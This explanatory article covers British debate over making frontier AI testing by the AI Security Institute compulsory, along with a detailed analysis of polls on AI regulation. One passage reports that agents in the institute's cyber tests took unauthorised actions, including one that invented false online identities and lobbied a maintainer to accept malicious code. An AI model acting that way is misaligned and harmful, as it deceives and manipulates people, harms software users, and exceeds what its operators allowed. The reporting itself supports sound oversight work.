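# British polling on frontier AI law and legal powers for the AI Security Institute

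## What is the AI Security Institute, and what law has been proposed?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Britain has no law written specifically for them, although ministers first promised a bill in 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the models for dangerous abilities, but only with the companies' permission. Since 2023 pollsters have asked the British public whether binding law should replace this arrangement. Their questions range from whether companies should have to hand over models for testing to whether Parliament should ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

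### Testing by consent

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until ministers renamed it in February 2025. At the summit, Tech Monitor reported, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an agreement to let partner governments evaluate their models for risks before release, which is known as pre-deployment testing. The agreement is a voluntary commitment, so a company can go back on it without breaking any law.

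Some developers did not keep to it. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some companies' models before release. Embarrassment was about the only sanction available, and the committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name those companies publicly, in remarks carried by Wired-Gov.

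Access has since improved. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as reported in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists. Its funding is £80 million a year, which Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), compared with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

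In one round of tests from July 2026, for example, AISI set AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) to work on cyber security exercises. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' own cyber filters to find the most the models could do. eWeek reported that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions over 122 runs, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by inventing false online identities and lobbying one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Ordinary customers do not use the models under such conditions, so the count is better evidence of what a tester with early access and few restrictions can find than of everyday risk.

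AISI also briefs ministers. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they believed AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed how uncertain they were (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

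AISI has no statutory powers, which are powers granted by an Act of Parliament. Regulators use such powers to demand documents, inspect premises, impose fines or forbid a sale. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI cannot legally make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. They rate its record highly, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but warn that its access has been under threat. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written ministerial statement to Parliament, supports this warning. It describes weeks of work with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, which a legal right of access would have made unnecessary. People disagree about whether AISI should become a regulator, and some who admire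 its research want to keep research and regulation separate.

Regulators already apply laws on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety to AI, as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) sets out. Those laws govern particular uses and harms, but do not require anyone to examine a frontier model before it goes on sale.

### The bill that ministers promised

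Labour fought the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that the leading developers needed a legally binding element. Tech Monitor reported that the planned bill would turn the agreements into law and make the institute an arm's-length body, publicly funded but separate from Kyle's department. Kyle expected to legislate in 2025. The plan, as reported, did not include a power to stop a model that tested badly.

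No bill appeared in 2025. The Guardian reported in February that ministers were holding back, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that this bill would have to wait for a later session of Parliament. On 10 December the MP Iqbal Mohamed told the Commons that Britain still lacked ways to enforce rules on automated tools (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His complaint concerned AI services in general, not the testing of frontier models.

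The King's Speech in May 2026, in which the monarch read out the government's programme of new laws, did not settle the matter. In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer said the government was bringing in legislation on cyber security across many sectors but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself all reported agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended. The minister summarised the cases for Parliament on 7 September in Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He added that, in AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

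The government's position was unclear for a few weeks. In mid-September a spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing framework would always be enough, Business Quarter reported. On 18 September the Guardian reported that the plans for compulsory testing had lapsed. Five days later Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, that he was still considering the full range of possible interventions. Both accounts can be true, since a plan can lapse without anyone ruling it out. The minister was blunter at Labour's party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

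Burnham's government set out its policy on 12 October 2026. In the written statement of that day Narayan announced:

- an extension of the programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software, after pilots had dealt with 1,352 of them across 18 departments;
- plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm;
- possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, so that operators would identify and report near misses involving AI;
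- work on ways to verify developers' claims, and a taskforce under Lord Vallance reporting to the prime minister.

The measures did not include compulsory testing. AISI would continue to examine new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on the same voluntary basis.

In his speech that day, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister promised that "We will legislate wherever necessary". He said that early factory laws had achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors, and that the lesson was to build expert institutions and not merely to pass laws. This is an awkward precedent for a voluntary system, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors the right to enter a mill without its owner's consent, and AISI has no comparable right. The minister could only appeal to the AI companies, urging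 them in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks.

A week later the government did seek new powers. It tabled an amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to later regulations and consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read what seems to be the same text far more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. How far the powers go is unclear, and much will depend on regulations that have not yet been written. Ministers have not presented the amendment as the testing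 law that Kyle promised, and their statements in December make it hard to read it that way.

### Ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, the fullest official list of what British law lacks. The committee praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and noted that it is "not a regulator". Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, belong to the governing party.

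Three of the gaps closely match the questions that pollsters ask. First, no statute entitles AISI or anyone else to see a model, so a company can lawfully decline to share one. Second, developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. A rule requiring proof would shift the burden to the company from outside testers, who currently have to find the danger. Third, nobody has a specific power to restrict or halt deployment because a model is dangerous, so if AISI concluded that a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer could still deploy it.

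The other seven are less familiar from polls:

- Nobody has defined which harms, and how much risk, are acceptable.
- Nobody independently verifies what companies claim about safety.
- Controls are too weak on training, on containment, and on the use of models inside the companies before release.
- Developers have no duty to report incidents.
- Safeguards are too weak for releases that no one can reverse. The committee was worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are difficult to control afterwards.
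- People whom AI harms have inadequate routes to redress.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee did not think one statute would close all these gaps. It proposed targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. A select committee can only make recommendations, which ministers are free to reject.

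After the report, the government first sought international agreement. On 30 November Burnham proposed four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that he wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's own. They are similar in substance, but Burnham was asking companies to cooperate and other governments to agree, and he did not announce a frontier AI bill.

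The question came up again within a week, when Metreweli called on 5 December for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicines. On the BBC the next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing. Business Quarter reported his argument that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain it, and Britain might lose access to the technology as a result. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. The committee had also recognised that most of the leading developers have their headquarters outside British jurisdiction, but still wanted statutory powers. The two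 sides disagree about how much a medium-sized market can demand of foreign companies that want to sell in it. As of early December 2026, testing remained voluntary and the government had announced no plan to change that.

### Four proposals that polls blur

A poll that finds support for "regulating AI" could be measuring support for any of several laws. One is a general AI law, covering all uses of the technology. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) makes a case for this kind of law. Its concerns include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places, and it calls the present law "patchy and confused", with no single body co-ordinating regulation. Little of this has to do with whether AISI gets early access to new frontier models.

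The other three proposals do concern the most advanced systems. Compulsory testing is what Kyle promised in 2024. A blocking power is a legal power to stop the release or use of a model; the committee's "power to stop" is one version, and the so-called "kill switch" amendment another. A ban on superintelligence, the aim of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, would forbid a kind of system outright. Suppose that a developer finishes a model able to plan and carry out a serious cyberattack, and that Parliament has passed only one of the four:

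| The only law in force | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| General AI law | Duties apply to those who build or use it for purposes such as hiring or policing. Unless the law adds a testing rule, AISI need not see it before release. |
| Compulsory testing | AISI examines it and reports the danger. The company may still release it. |
| Blocking power | The government can order the company to hold it back or withdraw it, provided that somebody has found the danger. |
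| Superintelligence ban | Nothing, unless the model meets the legal definition of superintelligence. If it does, developing it is already an offence. |

Someone could consistently want any one of these and oppose the rest. The ban is the furthest from current practice, as no country has a law specific to superintelligence. Narayan has argued that Britain effectively has a ban already, because it lacks the data centres and copyright law impedes training such a model. Breese reported that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated English law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a prohibition on training.

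### Polling terms

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards, and the pollster draws a sample from it. Weighting then corrects the sample's make-up. If young adults form 10% of the population but only 5% of respondents, for example, each young respondent counts double. For a random-probability sample, researchers instead pick people by chance from a list such as postal addresses, so nobody can volunteer. The margin of error is how far chance in sampling alone would usually move a result, about two percentage points either way for a figure near 50% in a random sample of 2,000. It doesn't cover errors caused by slanted questions or by differences between people who join panels and people who don't. Leaving out "don't know" answers also changes the result. If 60% are in favour, 20% against and 20% unsure, support rises to 75% when the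 unsure are excluded.

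## Who has polled the British public on this, and how?

Several of the most quoted results on frontier AI come from polls that YouGov ran for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI paid for the questions and helped to choose them. YouGov also runs its own polls on AI, as do research institutes, universities, a think tank and other polling companies. The surveys differ a good deal in their recruitment methods and in how much their sponsors published.

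### ControlAI

ControlAI's main method in Britain is to brief politicians one at a time. The most detailed account of this work is a 2026 assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who declare a conflict of interest because their group collaborates with ControlAI. By their count, ControlAI had 9 to 15 full-time staff over 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on Parliament. In December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, the staff began warning parliamentarians that superintelligence could cause human extinction and asking each one to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About half of those they met who were not already supporters signed.

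ControlAI uses polls to argue that voters agree with the signatories. It gave its January 2025 results exclusively to TIME. Perrigo (2025) reported them in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, alongside the statement, which then had 16 signatures from both main parties. ControlAI's executive director, Andrea Miotti, told him that "the British public is very clear about what they want" and that ministers should keep their promises. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. It is unclear how much the polling contributed. lgonza credits the briefings for most of the growth and attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from the public.

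ControlAI released its October 2023 poll a week before the Bletchley Park summit and its January 2025 poll a few days before the AI summit in Paris. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) describes the measures tested in the second poll, such as licensing developers and monitoring large computing clusters, as ones that the group champions. An MP can learn from the answers whether these measures are popular, but not whether voters would have picked them from a longer list.

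### What the client controls, and what the pollster controls

A client chooses a poll's subject, timing and sample size, agrees the wording with the pollster, and decides which results to announce. The pollster finds the respondents, weights the answers and produces the tables. YouGov drew ControlAI's respondents from its own panel, so the campaign did not recruit them. YouGov can also keep some control over publication. Under the terms of GLA Opinion Research's *AI for Londoners Polling* (2025), which YouGov carried out for the Greater London Authority, nobody may publish the data without the consent of both YouGov and the client.

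YouGov belongs to the British Polling Council, whose *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires members to name the client and give the dates, method, population and sample size of any published poll. Within two working days, they must also post full tables on their website or supply them on request. The tables must show the exact questions in the order asked, with every answer option, and the company must explain its weighting.

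A client may keep a poll private, but once it announces some of the results, the pollster must disclose the details behind them. The pollster must also release unpublished findings that bear on the same topics or cast doubt on the published ones. So a client that had asked ten questions about AI law could not properly announce only the five most flattering answers.

The British Polling Council's remit does not cover whether a question was fair. Its *Making A Complaint* directs complaints about wording to the Market Research Society, a professional body with its own code of conduct, and complaints about newspaper coverage to the press regulators. The council also forbids members to present membership as a sign of quality. A poll can therefore meet every disclosure rule and still include a leading question, but anyone who looks up the tables can see it.

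The full results are worth checking because the client's summary can be imprecise. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) links to the full results but omits the sample size, and it misdates the EU referendum to 2017. The 2025 summary gives the sample size but not the question wording. In one sentence, ControlAI reports that 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, "particularly through" making AISI a regulator, which 74% supported. Perrigo describes the 74% as support for a Labour pledge to put the institute into law, with no mention of superintelligence. ControlAI seems to have linked the two answers itself.

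### The other surveys

YouGov also asks its own questions, without an outside client. It often puts a single question to a very large sample in one day, as in *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) and *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). It asked the first on 13 January 2025, three days before ControlAI's fieldwork began. Opinion can hardly have changed in three days, so a difference between the two polls is more likely to come from the questions. In September and December 2025, YouGov also asked about AI and technology regulation in several Western countries.

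The strongest sampling design is that of the 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. They used a panel run by NatCen, a social research organisation, which recruits members from random-probability studies. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 3,513 of the 5,650 members invited took part. NatCen interviewed 222 of them by telephone, which reaches some people an online poll would miss. The 62% response rate somewhat overstates participation because it excludes people who had earlier declined to join the panel.

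This survey has appeared under more than one title. The 2025 edition of *British Social Attitudes* (*BSA 42*), NatCen's long-running annual study, has a chapter on AI by Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), and a footnote confirms that the chapter uses the Ada and Turing data. The chapter and the institutes' own report therefore count as one survey, though commentators sometimes cite them separately.

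The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute had asked many of the same questions in November 2022 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). In that report, Modhvadia notes that the first wave covered Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom. This barely affects comparisons because Northern Ireland has under 3% of the UK's population. Opinion there would have to differ from Great Britain's by more than 30 points to shift a national figure by one point.

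The Ada Lovelace Institute polled another 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an opinion article, presents the results and argues that AI should be "safe before sale". The institute is a research body, but it too has a position on the law.

Diffusion, a research consultancy, ran its survey with CPS Insights and had YouGov collect the answers. Stone (2026) published the results in *The UK AI Compass*, along with advice to campaigners, funders and regulators on how to build support for AI safeguards. According to Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the sample deliberately included extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters from marginal seats. The long questionnaire included an experiment in which respondents saw a neutral, American or Chinese framing before answering some policy questions again.

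Only 14.7% of Diffusion's respondents recalled voting Conservative in 2024, against 23.7% in the actual result. Diffusion attributes the gap to faulty memory and did not weight by past vote. If the sample had too few Conservatives, the weighting does not directly correct for this. The effect on questions about regulation should be small, because Sippy and colleagues found that people on the left and right differ little on the subject.

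Verian, a polling company, also used a random sample, drawn from a panel that it recruits from a list of postal addresses. Its poll was much quicker than the Ada and Turing survey. It ran online only, over one long weekend, and about a quarter of those invited took part. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) thoroughly documents the poll, giving every question, every base and the figures before and after weighting. Its 18 tables cover use of AI tools, confidence in them and worries about them, but none concerns regulation.

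King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) is mostly about jobs. Opinium interviewed 2,000 members of the public aged 16 and over. It also interviewed separate samples of young people, students and employers, which should not be added to the main sample. The university adds rounded percentages when it combines answers such as "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree", so its totals can differ from Opinium's tables by a point or two.

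Public First, a polling and policy firm, gave respondents a long list of policies in its 2024 survey with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI. Dupont, Baron and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, let respondents answer that a policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later. A simple support-or-oppose question would have forced those people to pick a side. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports a sample of over 2,000 UK adults.

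| Sponsor | Pollster | Fieldwork | Sample | Sampling | Full tables public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | YouGov | 18–19 Oct 2023 | — | Online panel | Yes, linked from ControlAI's release |
| ControlAI | YouGov | 16–17 Jan 2025 | 2,344, UK | Online panel | ControlAI published a summary; council rules require tables online or on request |
| YouGov | YouGov | 13 Jan 2025 | 5,697, GB | Online panel | Yes, for the single question |
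| YouGov | YouGov | 19 Feb 2026 | 4,668, GB | Online panel | Yes, for the single question |
| YouGov | YouGov | Sept and Dec 2025 | Several countries | Online panel | Yes, in YouGov's archive |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute | — | Nov 2022 | Over 4,000, GB | Random-probability | Report with appendix |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes | NatCen | 25 Oct–24 Nov 2024 | 3,513, UK | Random-probability panel, web and phone | Detailed findings published |
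| Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by Parker | — | Late 2025 | 1,928, UK | — | — |
| Diffusion and CPS Insights | YouGov | 27 Nov–19 Dec 2025 | 2,911, UK (2,774 after weighting) | Online panel with extra minority and marginal-seat respondents | Report and interactive tools |
| Verian | Verian | 12–15 Dec 2025 | 1,427, GB | Random-sample panel, web only | Yes |
| King's College London | Opinium | 16–22 April 2026 | 2,000, UK, aged 16+ | Weighted on nine characteristics | Report with full answer scales |
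| Public First and the Center for Data Innovation | Public First | Before the election call of May 2024 | Over 2,000, UK | Nationally representative | Report with charts |

Two further surveys are useful for context. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, between 30 May and 4 June 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. In June 2026 Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for a report on people who limit their use of AI, published by King's College London and Responsible AI UK.

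### How precise are the figures?

For a simple random sample of n people, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer. The 1.96 makes the range wide enough to cover the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. The margin is widest when p is 50%, so pollsters normally quote that case. With the 2,344 people in ControlAI's second poll, 0.25 divided by 2,344 has a square root of about 0.0103, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.020, or ±2.0 points.

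The same calculation for Diffusion's 2,774 respondents gives ±1.9 points. Diffusion reports ±2.7, and the difference comes from weighting. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends heavily on fewer people, so the margin of error is larger. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. A common approximation is to add up the weights, square the total and divide by the sum of the squared weights.

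In the earlier example, young adults count double because they are 10% of the population but 5% of respondents. In a sample of 1,000, that is 50 people with a weight of 2, and everyone else has a weight of about 0.95. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,053, so the effective sample is 1,000 squared divided by 1,053, or about 950, which is only 5% smaller than the actual sample.

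Diffusion's corrections reduced precision far more. By the margin formula, ±2.7 points corresponds to about 1,300 people (0.9604 / 0.027²), less than half of the 2,774. Part of the loss comes from the extra respondents, whom Diffusion had to weight back down to their true share of the population. It also adjusted the sample to match the population on gender, age, region, ethnicity and education together, and gave a weight of zero to 137 people who declined to state their ethnicity or education. The report is still precise enough to distinguish 85% from 50%, but a gap of two or three points is too small to be meaningful.

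Verian's tables show that people who did not vote in 2024 made up 27% of those it interviewed but 46% of the population, so even a random-sample panel can have too few politically disengaged people. Correcting for past vote alone reduces the effective sample from 1,427 to about 1,190 at most, and widens the margin of error from ±2.6 points to at least ±2.8. YouGov also weighted ControlAI's poll, so that poll's margin of error is at least ±2.0 points.

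The difference between two polls is less certain than either poll's result. If each poll has a margin of ±2.0 percentage points, the difference has a margin of about ±2.8. Small subgroups have even wider margins. For 250 people, the formula gives ±6.2 points before any allowance for weighting.

All these calculations assume that chance is the only source of error. Election polls can be checked against real votes, and they have been less accurate than the formula implies. The British Polling Council requires its members to state that a party's true support has a two in three chance of being within 2 points of a poll's estimate, and a nine in ten chance of being within 4. Nobody has held a national vote on frontier AI, so polls on it have not been checked in this way.

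## Do Britons want binding law instead of voluntary commitments?

In surveys with very different sponsors, between 66% and 85% of Britons have favoured stronger or closer regulation of AI. But few of the questions offered voluntary commitments as the alternative, and most were about AI in general rather than frontier models.

Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* has the most direct comparison. In its survey of late 2025, 85% said the UK needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. Diffusion's summary instead describes the 10% as "confident in" such guidelines, but someone could be confident in them and still want a law. "Prefer" is probably closer to what respondents answered, because the figures add up to 95%, as you would expect from an either/or question with a few undecided people.

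"Voluntary industry guidelines" is also a poor description of what Britain has. The phrase suggests that companies write their own rules and check their own compliance, with no role for a body like AISI. A respondent who had never heard of AISI might have chosen stronger laws to get outside scrutiny that already exists in part. The 85% is therefore strong evidence that people reject self-regulation, but weaker evidence that they would replace AISI's voluntary access with a statutory right.

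People can be enthusiastic about AI and still want a law. In Diffusion's survey, ethnic minority respondents were more likely than White British respondents to be excited about AI (30% against 17%) and to have used AI tools (80% against 57%), but 79% of them wanted strong regulation, compared with 86% of White British respondents. Diffusion also sorted the public into six attitude groups, based partly on how worried people were about AI, so the 96% and 94% support it highlights in two of those groups is less striking than it looks. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* lists the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, as a partner in the survey.

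### Regulation or free development

In YouGov's international study of late 2025, English, Posthofen and colleagues asked whether it was more important for governments to "put effective regulations in place, even if this slows down" AI development, or for new technology to be "developed freely" in a less regulated industry. In Great Britain, 78% chose regulation and 8% chose free development. No other country in the study had a higher share choosing regulation. Romania had the lowest, at 55%. In Spain, where people felt far more positive about AI than Britons did, 73% still chose regulation.

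The wording probably increased support for regulation. Few people object to regulations described as effective, and the other option mentioned none of the possible benefits of free development, such as economic growth or new medicines.

English and colleagues also asked whether the UK should enforce its rules on large technology companies at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or ease off to improve relations with him. Britons chose enforcement by 75% to 9%. The result is relevant to the AI bill, which was reportedly delayed partly to stay in step with Washington. But the question covered technology companies in general, and the researchers warn that Trump's unpopularity probably explains a good part of the answer.

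King's College London found less support with a similar question in April 2026. Opinium asked respondents whether AI companies "should be closely regulated to minimise unintended harm", even if that slowed development and innovation, or should be "free to develop AI as fast as possible", even at the risk of unintended harm. Close regulation was chosen by 66% and fast development by 13%, while 21% did not know. The option of close regulation did not mention tighter rules than today's, so respondents who believed the companies were already closely regulated could have chosen it too.

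The survey was about jobs, and King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) presents close regulation, which 66% chose, as one of several measures for managing AI's effects on employment. Respondents had already answered a series of questions about redundancies and careers, so "unintended harm" may well have made them think of unemployment before cyberattacks or loss of control. Close regulation was still more popular than a tax on companies that replace workers with AI or a government guarantee of retraining, each of which 53% chose in other pairs of statements.

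Undecided people account for much of the 12-point gap between the YouGov and King's results. Among respondents who took a side, 91% favoured regulation in YouGov's survey (78 out of 86) and 84% did in the King's survey (66 out of 79). Employers, whom Opinium interviewed separately, were considerably more divided than the public. As with the public, 66% chose close regulation, but 29% chose free development and only 5% were unsure, so 69% of employers with an opinion favoured regulation.

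### AI in everyday services

In what is probably the most cited British finding on AI law, 72% of respondents to a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI technologies being used. The survey first asked about eight uses of AI, including police facial recognition, cancer scans, welfare decisions and driverless cars. It also included large language models, the technology behind chatbots, among the eight, but as a product that people use. Respondents could then tick as many of eight measures as they liked, which Sippy and colleagues list in full. The option that 72% ticked was "Laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses of technologies" and that also "guide the use of all AI technologies".

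It was more popular than clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision (65%) or information on how such decisions are made (61%). People also found it more reassuring than knowing that a government regulator had deemed the AI acceptable, which appealed to 58% of people on the left and 55% of those on the right.

People who ticked this option did not necessarily back a particular bill. They could tick every box, and nobody asked them to weigh a law against slower innovation or higher prices. The option combines bans on some uses with guidance for all of them, so it resembles a general AI law much more than the bill that Peter Kyle planned for a handful of developers. Someone who ticked it because of facial recognition might consider Kyle's bill irrelevant. The other 28% do not necessarily oppose regulation. Some may already be comfortable with AI, and others may think no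 law would make them comfortable.

In one survey, 72% of respondents said laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) accurately reports. NatCen says that 72% "support laws regulating AI use", which goes further than the answers do. NatCen's wording probably doesn't exaggerate the demand for control, however, because questions that asked directly about powers produced higher figures. In the same survey, nearly nine in ten thought it important that government or regulators could halt harmful AI products, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. In a later poll by the institute, 89% favoured an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*.

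The option had majority support on both the left (76%) and the right (70%), a small gap given how much the two sides usually disagree about regulating business. Libertarians supported it more than authoritarians did (77% to 67%), even though libertarians tend to dislike state intervention. Authoritarians were much keener than libertarians on police facial recognition and on AI in welfare decisions, which probably made them less willing to support an option that begins with prohibiting certain uses. When Sippy and colleagues controlled for other characteristics, digital skills and household income were more strongly related to views on regulation than politics was.

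### Rules for building frontier models

The questions about how companies develop the most capable models come from ControlAI's polls and are worded here as the campaign summarises them. In October 2023, 69% said the government should be able to regulate "contemporary state-of-the-art AI", the closest phrase to "frontier AI" in any of these surveys. A respondent could agree that the government should have this ability and still want it used sparingly.

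In the same poll, 71% thought that policy should regulate the creation of AI models, as opposed to their deployment. A rule that applies only at release does not cover models that a company builds and uses internally, which is one of the gaps that the Commons business committee identified. The poll also found that 74% wanted companies to have to register large training runs, in which a developer makes a model by feeding data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Registration would give the government advance notice of a powerful model, but would not by itself let anyone stop the run.

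ControlAI's January 2025 poll found 76% in favour of monitoring large computing clusters, the collections of linked chips used to train models. Monitoring would complement registration, since a government watching the clusters could notice a large training run that nobody had registered. Very few companies train models on this scale, which fits the campaign's aim, as Andrea Miotti described it to Perrigo, of "narrow, targeted, surgical" regulation for the most powerful models. Such a law would not cover the use of AI in welfare decisions or police cameras.

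In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 79% said technology companies should be liable for harms that their technology causes. This was the most popular of the poll's items on company duties, and it isn't specific to frontier AI. In 2025, 82% supported legal frameworks to hold companies accountable for harms related to AI. Liability applies after harm has occurred, but it gives companies a financial reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to approve anything, so some people who favour it may see it as a substitute for rules on development. The liability question did not mention that a victim has to show what caused the harm, or that a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

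ControlAI argues that answers to the technical questions show real conviction, because most people gave a view when they could have chosen "don't know". In the same poll, 86% supported a ban on deepfakes, a familiar subject, and 5% opposed it, leaving 9% with no view. About twice as many answered "don't know" on training runs (18%) and the creation of models (20%). Technical wording put some people off answering, but it did not turn many of them into opponents.

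| Proposition | Source | For | Against | Took no side | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger laws, not voluntary guidelines | Diffusion, 2025 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 89% |
| Effective regulation, even if AI develops more slowly | English and colleagues, 2025 | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| Close regulation of AI companies, even if innovation slows | King's College London, 2026 | 66% | 13% | 21% | 84% |
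| Compulsory registration of large training runs | ControlAI, 2023 | 74% | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| Regulation of the creation of AI models | ControlAI, 2023 | 71% | 9% | 20% | 89% |
| Limits on AI models that we do not currently understand | ControlAI, 2023 | 69% | 11% | 20% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes | ControlAI, 2023 | 86% | 5% | 9% | 95% |

Among people who took a side, support for every measure except the deepfake ban falls between 84% and 91%. ControlAI's results on frontier development are similar to those of YouGov and King's College London on AI in general, so unusual wording alone is unlikely to explain the campaign's majorities. The similarity also suggests that many respondents were expressing a broad view that somebody should control AI, whichever measure they were asked about.

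### Has support risen?

Only one of these questions gives a clear answer. The share who said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%, and Parker confirms that the institutes asked the same question both times. The rise is too large to be due to chance, which would usually move the difference by about two points either way with samples this large, or about three if weighting had halved both effective samples.

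The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute collected the answers behind the 62% in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, though reports often date the figure to 2023, when the results came out. The change therefore covers the two years in which chatbots became widely known. NatCen reports that over the same period concern increased about five of the six technologies covered in both waves, most sharply about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare, from 44% to 59%.

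ControlAI's liability figure rose from 79% to 82%, but the campaign described the two questions differently, so the wording may have changed. If the 2023 poll had about 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 2.4 points before weighting, so the rise would be only borderline significant even with identical wording. The 74% for registering training runs and the 76% for monitoring clusters concern different measures, so they do not form a trend.

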